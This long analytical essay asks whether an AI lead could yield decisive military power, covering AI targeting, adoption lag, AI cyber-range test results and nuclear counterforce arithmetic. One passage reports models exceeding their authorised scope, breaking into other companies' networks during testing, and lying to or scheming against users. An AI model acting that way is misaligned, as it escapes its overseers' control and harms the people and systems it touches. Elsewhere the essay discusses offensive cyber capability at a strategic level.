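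The faster AI picks targets, the harder it is to check them all. At 5,000 targets a day, an error rate of 1 per cent means 50 wrong targets. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each target, the checks take 833 hours a day, so an army needs just over 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. It can employ that many, skip some of the checks or process fewer targets. In the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the American military missed a note saying that one target was a school. An optional vetting step might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone began it.

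The right standard for an AI system is whether it does better than the people it replaces, who also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. AI may do better in some tasks, but showing that it does takes time. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 consecutive uses without a failure. If a new model arrives every 30 days, they need 100 flawless trials a day to finish before they have to start again. Simulations can supply enough trials, but the results hold only for the conditions that testers thought to include. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, tactics that testers might not think to simulate.

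A model that goes beyond its orders is harder to deal with than one that makes mistakes. Commanders can't plan around a system that may decide to strike something outside its assigned area to help the mission, as they can around a drone that misses one target in five. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Biddle notes that software from both OpenAI and Anthropic has broken into other companies' networks during testing. CNAS (2026) also warns that general-purpose models can be hacked and manipulated, and have lied to and schemed against their users. More capable models do not necessarily have less of this problem, because a better planner finds more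 ways around a restriction.

For that reason, the leading state's most powerful model might be the one its generals are least willing to connect to weapons. A weaker but predictable model could be more useful to them, and the rival state may already have one.

### Could AGI shorten the lag?

People cause most of these delays, so AGI might shorten them by taking over the work. It could write doctrine and test it in millions of simulated battles, connect old software to new, prepare the documents for certification and coach every soldier individually. It would also solve much of the data problem. In 2024 an Army official described the service's data as scattered and unlabelled, and an AGI could label all of it in days. However, it could not recover data that was never stored, and the Navy was storing only a tiny share of what its warships produced.

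Past adoption times suggest where the savings would be large.

| Innovation | Start | Effective use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | first full-length deck, 1918 | Midway, 1942 | 24 years |
| THAAD missile interceptor | contract, 1992 | first system fielded, 2008 | 16 years |
| MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter drone | contract, 2012 | cleared for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| German panzer divisions | first three formed, 1935 | France, 1940 | 4.5 years |
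| LUCAS attack drone | contract, summer 2025 | Iran, 2026 | under a year |

THAAD failed tests for years, which its manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. An AGI might have foreseen many of the faults. The Fire Scout first flew in 2013, the year after its contract, but needed six more years of development and assessment, and the Navy decided in 2024 to retire it. AI could do some of the analysis in that assessment overnight, but the assessment also required flying. LUCAS was fielded quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. A very small company copied Iran's Shahed, which had already proved itself, and American forces used the copy for a job they already did.

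The panzer divisions are the hardest case for the argument that an AGI's advice would speed up adoption. Good ideas about armoured warfare were in print in several countries in the 1920s and 1930s, and the French colonel Charles de Gaulle published his own in 1934. His superiors rejected them. An AGI would presumably argue better than de Gaulle and could support its case with simulations, but the generals would still have to accept its advice and give up the units on which they had built their careers. They would also need reason to trust the AGI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends training officers to rely on AI with "earned confidence". People gain that confidence by using a system and seeing where it fails.

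A government could bypass its existing army by building a new one out of robots. This is the strongest answer to Horowitz, because a force without soldiers has no habits to unlearn. Ukraine took a small step in that direction in 2024, when it made drone units a separate branch of its armed forces. But on the estimates of factory growth, robots would take years to build in large numbers. They would also need AI that works at the front. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, and an enemy can cut that connection by jamming. Steckler finds that the best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. Above all, the government would have to give one system control of most of its armed force, so the doubts about models that exceed their authority would apply to the whole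 army at once.

War would make governments less cautious. Steckler expects a total war against an equal enemy to lower most barriers to adoption, since a state fighting for survival can lose as much by fielding a weapon too late as too early. But he thinks that technical and industrial problems would remain and that by then it might be too late to redesign doctrine, units and supply. A threatened rival would face the same pressure, perhaps sooner. A frightened follower in AI may reorganise its forces faster than a confident leader, as Germany did after 1935.

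Armed forces adopt AI fastest where a small group of specialists can use it with equipment they already have and few other people need to change how they work, as is now the case for military hackers.

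## Whether AI could give one side control of cyberspace

Military hackers can put a better model to use quickly, so a short AI lead could become military power soonest in hacking. The extreme case is Mitre's wonder weapon, a "splendid first cyber strike". He borrows the term from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Mitre's cyber version "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". The attacker would then control cyberspace, in the sense that its own networks would keep working and the enemy could not hit back at them.

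Mitre asked senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, go further and imagine a state using the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to attack its adversaries' cyber defences. But hacking, like weapons research, includes steps that more thinking does not speed up.

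### What an attack needs

Suppose a state wants to blind an enemy's air-defence network for the hour in which its bombers arrive. Its hackers must get into the network, learn it well enough to know what would make it fail, and be able to make it fail in that hour. Until then they must stay hidden, because a victim who finds them can undo months of work fairly easily. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, explains in Lawfare that the victim can revoke the stolen credentials, repair the flaw and delete the malicious software.

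AI helps with some of these tasks more than others. It has helped most with finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. It can also read a system's manuals and source code far faster than a person, but a rival's air-defence software is secret, so the hackers may have to study it from inside the network, where someone may notice them. AI makes access easier if the network connects to the internet, but much less so if it does not. The timing of an attack depends on a war plan and on the enemy not replacing the equipment first.

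AI would also relieve a shortage of experts. Timothy Neslony, a retiring US Air Force officer with 20 years in offensive cyber operations, writes in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026) that only a few dozen of the roughly 6,200 people in US Cyber Command's 135 operational teams can build a tool and adapt it in the middle of an operation. The rest depend on ready-made tools, which often don't fit the target in a crisis, and then the operation stalls. Neslony wants to build the experts' methods into AI agents that would handle reconnaissance, check that access still works and choose the tools. Agents would not shorten the wait for senior officials to approve an operation, so he would also let officers close to the fighting decide within agreed limits.

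### What the tests have found

The best public evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of short tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the same kind of measure METR uses, at 80 per cent reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

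In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly increase from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The margin is hard to measure because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, just six tasks take eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those six.

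A real attack links dozens of such steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Both ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model already has access when it starts.

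AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The range, which AISI announced on 1 December 2026, simulates the network of a company doing secret commercial research. It has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The builders did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. The model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research machines.

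GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and in one run a model solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

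At $168 a run, a state could attempt 1,000 such attacks for a fraction of the price of one Patriot interceptor. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol matters even more for the value of an AI lead, because the success rate on this range rose from zero to 100 per cent in one generation of models. A threshold effect of this kind would make a short lead dangerous.

However, several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a real armed force. Zero Energy had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to alarms, so a model that set one off could carry on. One of Windows's stronger protections was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, but a government could presumably arrange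 that too. The range contained no radios, radars or weapons, and the models did not have to disable anything at a set time.

In other ways, the test probably understates the danger. AISI gave the models no human help, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he also says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could go unnoticed by a capable security team.

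OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber in its framework for classifying dangerous capabilities. That is a company's judgement of its own product, but AISI's results are consistent with it. Neither the rating nor the range results show whether a model could disable a foreign army's networks, because nobody has tried.

### Speed, intensity and control

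The record of real attacks gives reasons to doubt that AI could give one side control of cyberspace. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that hackers must trade off speed (the time from starting an operation to its effect), intensity (how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches), and control over the target and the consequences. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes. If they break into more systems, an owner is more likely to notice. If they work carefully on sensitive targets, they may take years.

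He tested the argument on five cyber operations against Ukraine that he attributes to hackers working for Russia. Conditions favored the attackers because Russia knew Ukraine's language and much of its industrial equipment, and had spies in its institutions.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | systems back within about 20 hours, before the vote |
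| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | data destroyed in Ukraine and far beyond it |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | small disruption |

Maschmeyer finds that cyber operations played no part in Russia's seizure of Crimea or the fighting in the Donbas. Only NotPetya measurably affected the balance of power, by reducing Ukraine's national output, and its makers lost control of its spread.

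In the 2015 attack, the hackers took five months after the first break-in to reach the equipment that controlled the power supply and another 14 months to learn how to operate it. If AI had made that learning ten times faster, the preparation would have taken a little over six months instead of 19. AI might also have prevented the failure in 2016, when the hackers entered network addresses in the wrong form and the most destructive part of their software did nothing. But the 2015 attack succeeded largely by luck, because the power companies had discovered the break-in months earlier and none of them acted on it. An AI system that watched the network and removed intruders would have ended the operation before it had any effect.

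Neslony disagrees with Maschmeyer about what causes the trade-off between speed, intensity and control. He thinks it comes from the way the United States built its cyber force, with too few experts and too many approvals, and that the best operators already achieve all three together. But his cases are mostly small and urgent, such as finding a hostage within half an hour. He accepts that hardened targets like a nuclear plant or a power grid take months or years, and a splendid first cyber strike would have to disable hundreds of them. Maschmeyer allows for rare successes by hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. AI could make exceptional skill common, which would weaken his argument considerably, but hackers would still need exceptional luck.

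The most famous cyber attack on a hardened target is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to wreck centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took about five years to develop and relied on four flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010 because it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the plant. Outside analysts estimate it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

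The objection that victims can repair the damage is weaker in war. A six-hour blackout did little to Ukraine's economy, but a country could lose its air force if its radar failed for six hours while enemy bombers were on their way. The closest real case came about an hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, when Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's forces also used. The attack even cut the remote link to thousands of German wind turbines, but Ukraine's army switched to other communications and stopped the advance on Kyiv.

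### Disabling everything at once

Mitre's strike would need many effects like that at the same moment, and it would have to stop the people who could retaliate. If the rival had 135 cyber teams, as the American force does, and the strike had an independent 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, it would disable all 135 only 26 per cent of the time. If the chance were 95 per cent for each team, the strike would disable them all about once in 1,000 attempts, and on average it would leave six or seven working.

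The chances are not independent. If every team depended on the same software or the same headquarters network, one flaw might disable them all. But if one team found the intruders, it could warn the other 134. The rival can make the first outcome less likely by giving its teams different equipment and keeping copies of their tools offline.

A team can also retaliate with very little equipment, perhaps a few laptops and an internet connection in another country. Much of what it needs is already in place inside the attacker's territory, as hidden access to power companies, ports or military suppliers. To be safe from retaliation, the attacker would have to find and remove all of that access before it struck. A splendid first cyber strike therefore requires near-perfect defence of thousands of private networks as well as a highly successful attack, and the NCSC's warning suggests that few countries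 have defences close to that standard.

Isolated networks are a further obstacle. Summarising Fearon's chapter in their edited volume, Kreps and colleagues list "air-gapping", which means keeping a computer physically separate from outside networks, among the defences that even a very capable attacker would face. Air-gapping can fail. The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, but Stuxnet still reached them, probably on a removable drive. Nobody could steer Stuxnet once it was inside, however, so its makers had to anticipate everything it would meet. The strongest AI models run in data centres, so any software they sent into an isolated network would also have to work without them. Isolation also slows information sharing between the defender's units, so the leader would gain some advantage if fear of attack made a rival break up its own networks.

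The attacker must also decide to go to war without knowing whether its access still works. Neslony writes that footholds in enemy networks are fragile and often unusable when needed. The enemy may have updated a program or replaced a password without suspecting an intruder. An attacker can check that a foothold works, but each check risks revealing it, and the attacker cannot rehearse the whole strike. Maschmeyer concluded in a 2022 reply to a critic that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. In a war against a major power, the goal would be extremely important and urgent.

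### When the flaws run out

AI can repair flaws as well as exploit them, so it matters which use gains more as the technology improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, answer with a simple model. A defender's system contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has discovered. Their expected number is

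*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of flaws an attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and both sides get better at finding them at the same rate, the number the attacker can use rises and then falls.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
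| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search software a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. When both search almost all of it, the defender misses little. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and apply it to AI that finds flaws automatically. Better tools have the same effect as more searching by both sides, so they help attackers up to a point and defenders after it.

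The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender. New software brings new flaws, which favors the attacker unless the defender finds them faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous and expect the defender to win in the long run if its tools become good enough.

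The assumption that matters most for armed forces is that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. Suppose both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender has installed only half of its repairs. The attacker then has about 50 usable flaws, five times as many as with prompt repairs and twice the peak in the table. Haigh advises British organisations to repair flaws within hours, not days. An armed force may take months, because it must test any change to the software in a missile launcher, and the software in some old equipment cannot be repaired at all. A better model could therefore help a country's hackers long before it helped the engineers who maintain its weapons.

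The model also covers only software flaws. The hackers who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 first got in because an employee opened a malicious email attachment. People will still make such mistakes after every software flaw is fixed, although an AI that screened every message first could prevent many of them.

Nobody knows where the world is on the curve. Two models found routes into Zero Energy that its expert builders had not planted, which suggests that well-defended networks still contain many undiscovered weaknesses. On that part of the curve, better AI helps the attacker. But Zero Energy is only one network, and AISI also notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

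### When only one side has the stronger AI

The rise and fall in the table assumes that both sides make equal effort, and an AI lead removes that equality. Suppose the leader's AI can find 80 of the 100 flaws in each side's systems and the rival's can find 10. By the same formula, the leader has 72 usable flaws in the rival's systems and the rival has two in the leader's. This is the strongest theoretical case for a cyber monopoly, and it requires only a large gap in ability, even a brief one.

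The leader may find it hard to keep both advantages, though, because the two sides run much of the same commercial software. If the leader finds a flaw in a widely used program and tells the maker, the rival can install the resulting fix too. If it keeps the flaw secret for its hackers to use, its own banks and power companies remain exposed. It can avoid this choice only where it can quietly fix its own copies, which is feasible for some military systems but not for a whole economy.

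The gap may not last long either. According to Haigh, AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to six months, so he expects abilities like GPT-6 Astra's to become available to anyone during 2027. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. Unreleased systems could make the true lead longer.

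Whether six months is enough depends on how long the attack takes to prepare. Suppose the rival obtains equal AI after six months and then needs two more to search its networks and remove the intruders. If the leader needed 19 months to prepare, as the hackers did in 2015, the rival would have cleaned its networks almost a year earlier. If AI cut the preparation to about six months, the leader would have less than two months to strike. If AI cut it to one month, the leader would have seven months and could use some of that time to check and widen its access.

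Before AI, serious cyberattacks took many months to prepare. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is for a small office network with no one defending it. The time needed to attack a foreign air-defence system lies somewhere between these figures, and the case for a decisive cyber strike depends on it being much closer to 15.4 hours. A rival can act before it has equal AI, since public test results give it reason to isolate its most important systems immediately. Even if all its networks failed, it would still have its nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib point out that these are not networked and so cannot be hacked directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

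## Whether AI could remove a rival's power of nuclear retaliation

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Taking that ability away is the hardest thing anyone expects an AI lead to achieve because, unlike in a conventional battle, the attacker has to succeed almost completely. If it destroyed 95 per cent of the enemy's nuclear warheads, the rest might still destroy its largest cities within the hour.

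Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so tanks, soldiers and money count for much less. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He thinks even enormous AI-driven growth would not change that.

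Most of the debate concerns three states, each with land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads for military use | about 3,700 | about 4,300 | low 600s |
| Missile submarines | 14 | about 12 | 6 |
| Long-range missiles on land | 400, in silos | about 330, in silos and on trucks | about 490 launchers, many of them empty |

The Chinese warhead figure is a Pentagon estimate reported in Arms Control Today, which also reports that China has put missiles in some 100 of its new silos. The other warhead and submarine figures are 2025 estimates by the Federation of American Scientists. Each of these states keeps only some of its submarines at sea in peacetime.

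### The survival arithmetic

If an attack destroys each of *n* weapons independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*^*n*.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 20 weapons | 100 weapons | 400 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost nil |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

As in a cyber strike, attacks on different weapons tend to succeed or fail together. If software mistakes a new kind of decoy for a missile launcher, it will probably do so everywhere. In the extreme case, either every attack succeeds or every attack fails. If the chance of success is 95 per cent, no weapons survive 95 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for independent attacks on 100 weapons with the same chance of success each. But all 100 weapons survive the other 5 per cent of the time. The average number of surviving weapons is five in both cases.

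An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is sound and destroys each of 100 weapons with probability 0.999, and a 10 per cent chance that a shared flaw leaves half of them intact. The attacker then has an 81 per cent chance of complete success and a 10 per cent chance of facing about 50 surviving weapons. For a given average failure rate, correlated failures make complete success more likely, but they also make it more likely that many weapons survive, which would worry an attacker who needs certainty. A defender can reduce the correlation by keeping several kinds of weapon, since a breakthrough in finding submarines doesn't help to find truck-mounted missiles.

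Missile defence gives the attacker a second chance. If it stops each surviving weapon with probability *d*, the chance that nothing lands is (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))^*n*. For 100 weapons, this gives:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | No defence | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A defence that stops 90 per cent of warheads has about the same effect as a tenfold cut in the number of surviving missiles. However, the table assumes that each missile carries one warhead. If each carries four, and the defence has to hit them separately, the 61 per cent in the top row falls to 18 per cent.

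### Silos and airfields

Satellites can photograph silos under construction, so an attacker knows where they are and mainly needs accuracy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that technology is eroding the protection silos once gave. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their International Security brief summarising their research, one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

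A standard approximation puts the chance that a warhead destroys its target at 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*E*)²), where *R* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the target and *E* is the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land. With the same warhead, raising the chance from 9 to 90 per cent requires enough added accuracy to cut *E* to about a fifth.

If each warhead has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads will destroy it 99 per cent of the time and three will destroy it 99.9 per cent of the time. Against 200 silos, two warheads per silo have a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and three per silo have an 82 per cent chance. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, so it could spare the 600 needed for three per silo. China could not do the same to the United States, because it has about 600 warheads for 400 occupied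 American silos, and one warhead per silo would leave about 40 missiles.

Most of this improvement did not come from recent AI, which can add little against targets that can't move. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects AI to improve guidance enough for attackers to use very small warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That would make it easier for a leader to consider an attack, but it wouldn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

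Bombers on the ground are easier targets still. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia by lorry and hit strategic bombers on their airfields with small conventional charges. The operation took about 18 months to prepare and did not use advanced AI. It reached one part of Russia's nuclear arsenal but left the missiles and submarines untouched.

The defender can save the missiles in its silos by launching on warning, firing them after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. Pimpale notes that a submarine near the coast, or a weapon already in orbit, could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Cyber attacks or a staged incident could delay them further.

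To strike before the defender could order retaliation, an attacker would have to bring enough submarines within range unnoticed, or put nuclear weapons in orbit in breach of the Outer Space Treaty. The defender could respond by shortening its launch procedures, but this would make a mistaken launch more likely. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a full Soviet attack for several minutes. A state that allowed itself only five minutes to decide might have fired.

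### Submarines

Submarines at sea are the part of an arsenal most likely to survive. Sam Winter-Levy explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another.

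AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint patterns that human analysts miss. It could also steer underwater drones or break into the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines. But a state would still need to have sensors and drones in place across tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. This shows that tracking a whole fleet is possible in principle, but those submarines were noisier than modern ones, so it doesn't prove that a navy could do it now. An attacker today might also avoid searching the ocean by keeping drones outside the enemy's ports and following each submarine as it leaves. China has only six missile submarines, so a few dozen drones might be enough if they could keep up and stay undetected. But China could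 sweep the approaches to its ports for drones, or send out several noisy decoys with each submarine.

An attacker also needs to know where a submarine is when the weapon arrives. Suppose a submarine moves at 9 kilometres an hour and a nuclear explosion would sink it within 5 kilometres. If the last sighting is *t* hours old, the attacker needs at least (9*t*/5)² warheads to cover everywhere the submarine could have gone. For a single submarine, that is about three warheads after one hour, 324 after ten, and China's entire stock after 14. The speed and radius are invented, but whatever their true values, the number of warheads grows with the square of the delay. The attacker must therefore follow every submarine more or less continuously.

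Winter-Levy adds that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would let two through.

### Mobile launchers and sensor fusion

Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in forests and tunnels or under bridges. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, and the US Air Force's own postwar survey could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single launcher. Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors are much better now, and Lieber and Press conclude that states can no longer take concealment for granted.

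AI helps more with finding mobile missile launchers on land than it does at sea. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and Winter-Levy regards finding trucks in them as an ordinary pattern-recognition task. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives an AI system clear pictures to train on. AI could cut the area an attacker has to search, and therefore bomb, by orders of magnitude.

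The attacker still needs satellites that pass often enough to track a moving truck. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away by the time the missile lands. If each warhead destroys trucks within 4 kilometres, the attacker would need up to 56 warheads to cover the area. A missile that arrives in ten minutes would need about six. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the number of warheads in this calculation, though the real numbers would be lower because trucks keep mostly to roads.

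Decoys complicate the search further. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. If the attacker's software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers, the attacker fires at 185 targets and still misses five launchers. To hit those five, it must accept weaker evidence and attack many more decoys.

Edward Geist of RAND argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more sensors and computers will not enable a state to remove a rival's power of nuclear retaliation, for two reasons that Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. First, data may be wrong or planted, and analysts need a theory of which data to ignore that they cannot get from the data itself. Second, combining data from many sensors, called sensor fusion, can take any computer longer than the time available.

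Matching vehicles across satellite images can take a lot of computing time. If ten similar trucks appear in one image and ten in the next, there are 3.6 million ways to pair them, but a computer can find the best pairing quickly. A third image raises the number of combinations to 13 trillion, and for three or more images no known method is fast in every case. Ten trucks are still manageable, but thousands of vehicles with decoys among them may not be.

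Lin notes that ordinary cases may be much easier than the worst case, as with other hard computing problems, and that approximate answers can take far less computing power than exact ones. But an approximation good enough for most purposes may be useless in a disarming attack. If the best possible result is to find all 100 launchers, a method that guarantees at least half the best result guarantees finding only 50. Geist's argument makes it unsafe to assume that enough computing power will find every launcher, though it doesn't prove that an attacker would fail.

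The attacker could avoid most of this by striking without warning. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, emphasises that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where a surprise attack would hit them as easily as silos. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. Pimpale considers this peacetime attack the most technically feasible kind of disarming strike and writes that a successful one could begin and end a great-power conflict within hours.

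### Command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors and communications through which nuclear forces receive orders. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides its work into managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and carrying them out. An attacker who stopped orders from reaching the forces could keep missiles in their silos without destroying them.

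AI could help an attacker find flaws in the networks that carry launch orders and locate the people who give them. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a US launch, so Goldstein and Salib regard assassination as a possible way to disable the US arsenal for a time. The attacker would need large weapons to reach leaders in deep bunkers, and according to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, some bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for better targeting to matter.

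A cyber attack on a nuclear state's communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. Fearon notes that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before the defender restored its communications. But even a short delay could help the attacker a great deal. Suppose an attack gives each of 100 launchers a 95 per cent chance of destruction, and a two-hour breakdown in communications lets the attacker find the survivors and strike them with the same chance of success. Each launcher then has a 99.75 per cent chance of destruction, and the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to 78 per cent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyber attack that gives the attacker time in this way the most plausible route to disarming a nuclear state.

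Several states have already prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Besides isolating the networks, Fearon suggests strong encryption with random code tables on paper, which hackers can't read remotely. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people authority to launch and building automatic systems that fire unless someone sends a valid code at regular intervals.

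These last two measures could cause a nuclear war by accident, and a system that fires when it loses contact gives a hacker a way to start one. But they would greatly complicate an attack. The attacker also cannot test its software on a real nuclear network, because a test that went wrong might look like the start of a war.

### Interceptors and Golden Dome

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 per cent, if their failures were independent. Russia has well over 1,000 warheads on missiles, and the 44 interceptors could engage 11 of them at that rate, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11.

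Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States, with interceptors in space as well as on the ground. He announced the design in May 2025 and said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone, in numbers meant to counter one or two North Korean missiles, would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Congress provided about $24 billion in July. In November the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototype space-based interceptors, so that part of the shield was still at an early stage at the end of 2025.

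Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to hit a missile during the minutes when its engines are burning. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take over 1,600 interceptors in orbit. If China launched many missiles together from one region, each would need its own interceptors overhead. At 1,600 apiece, 100 missiles would require 160,000 interceptors, and more if their engines burned out sooner than the Hwasong-18's.

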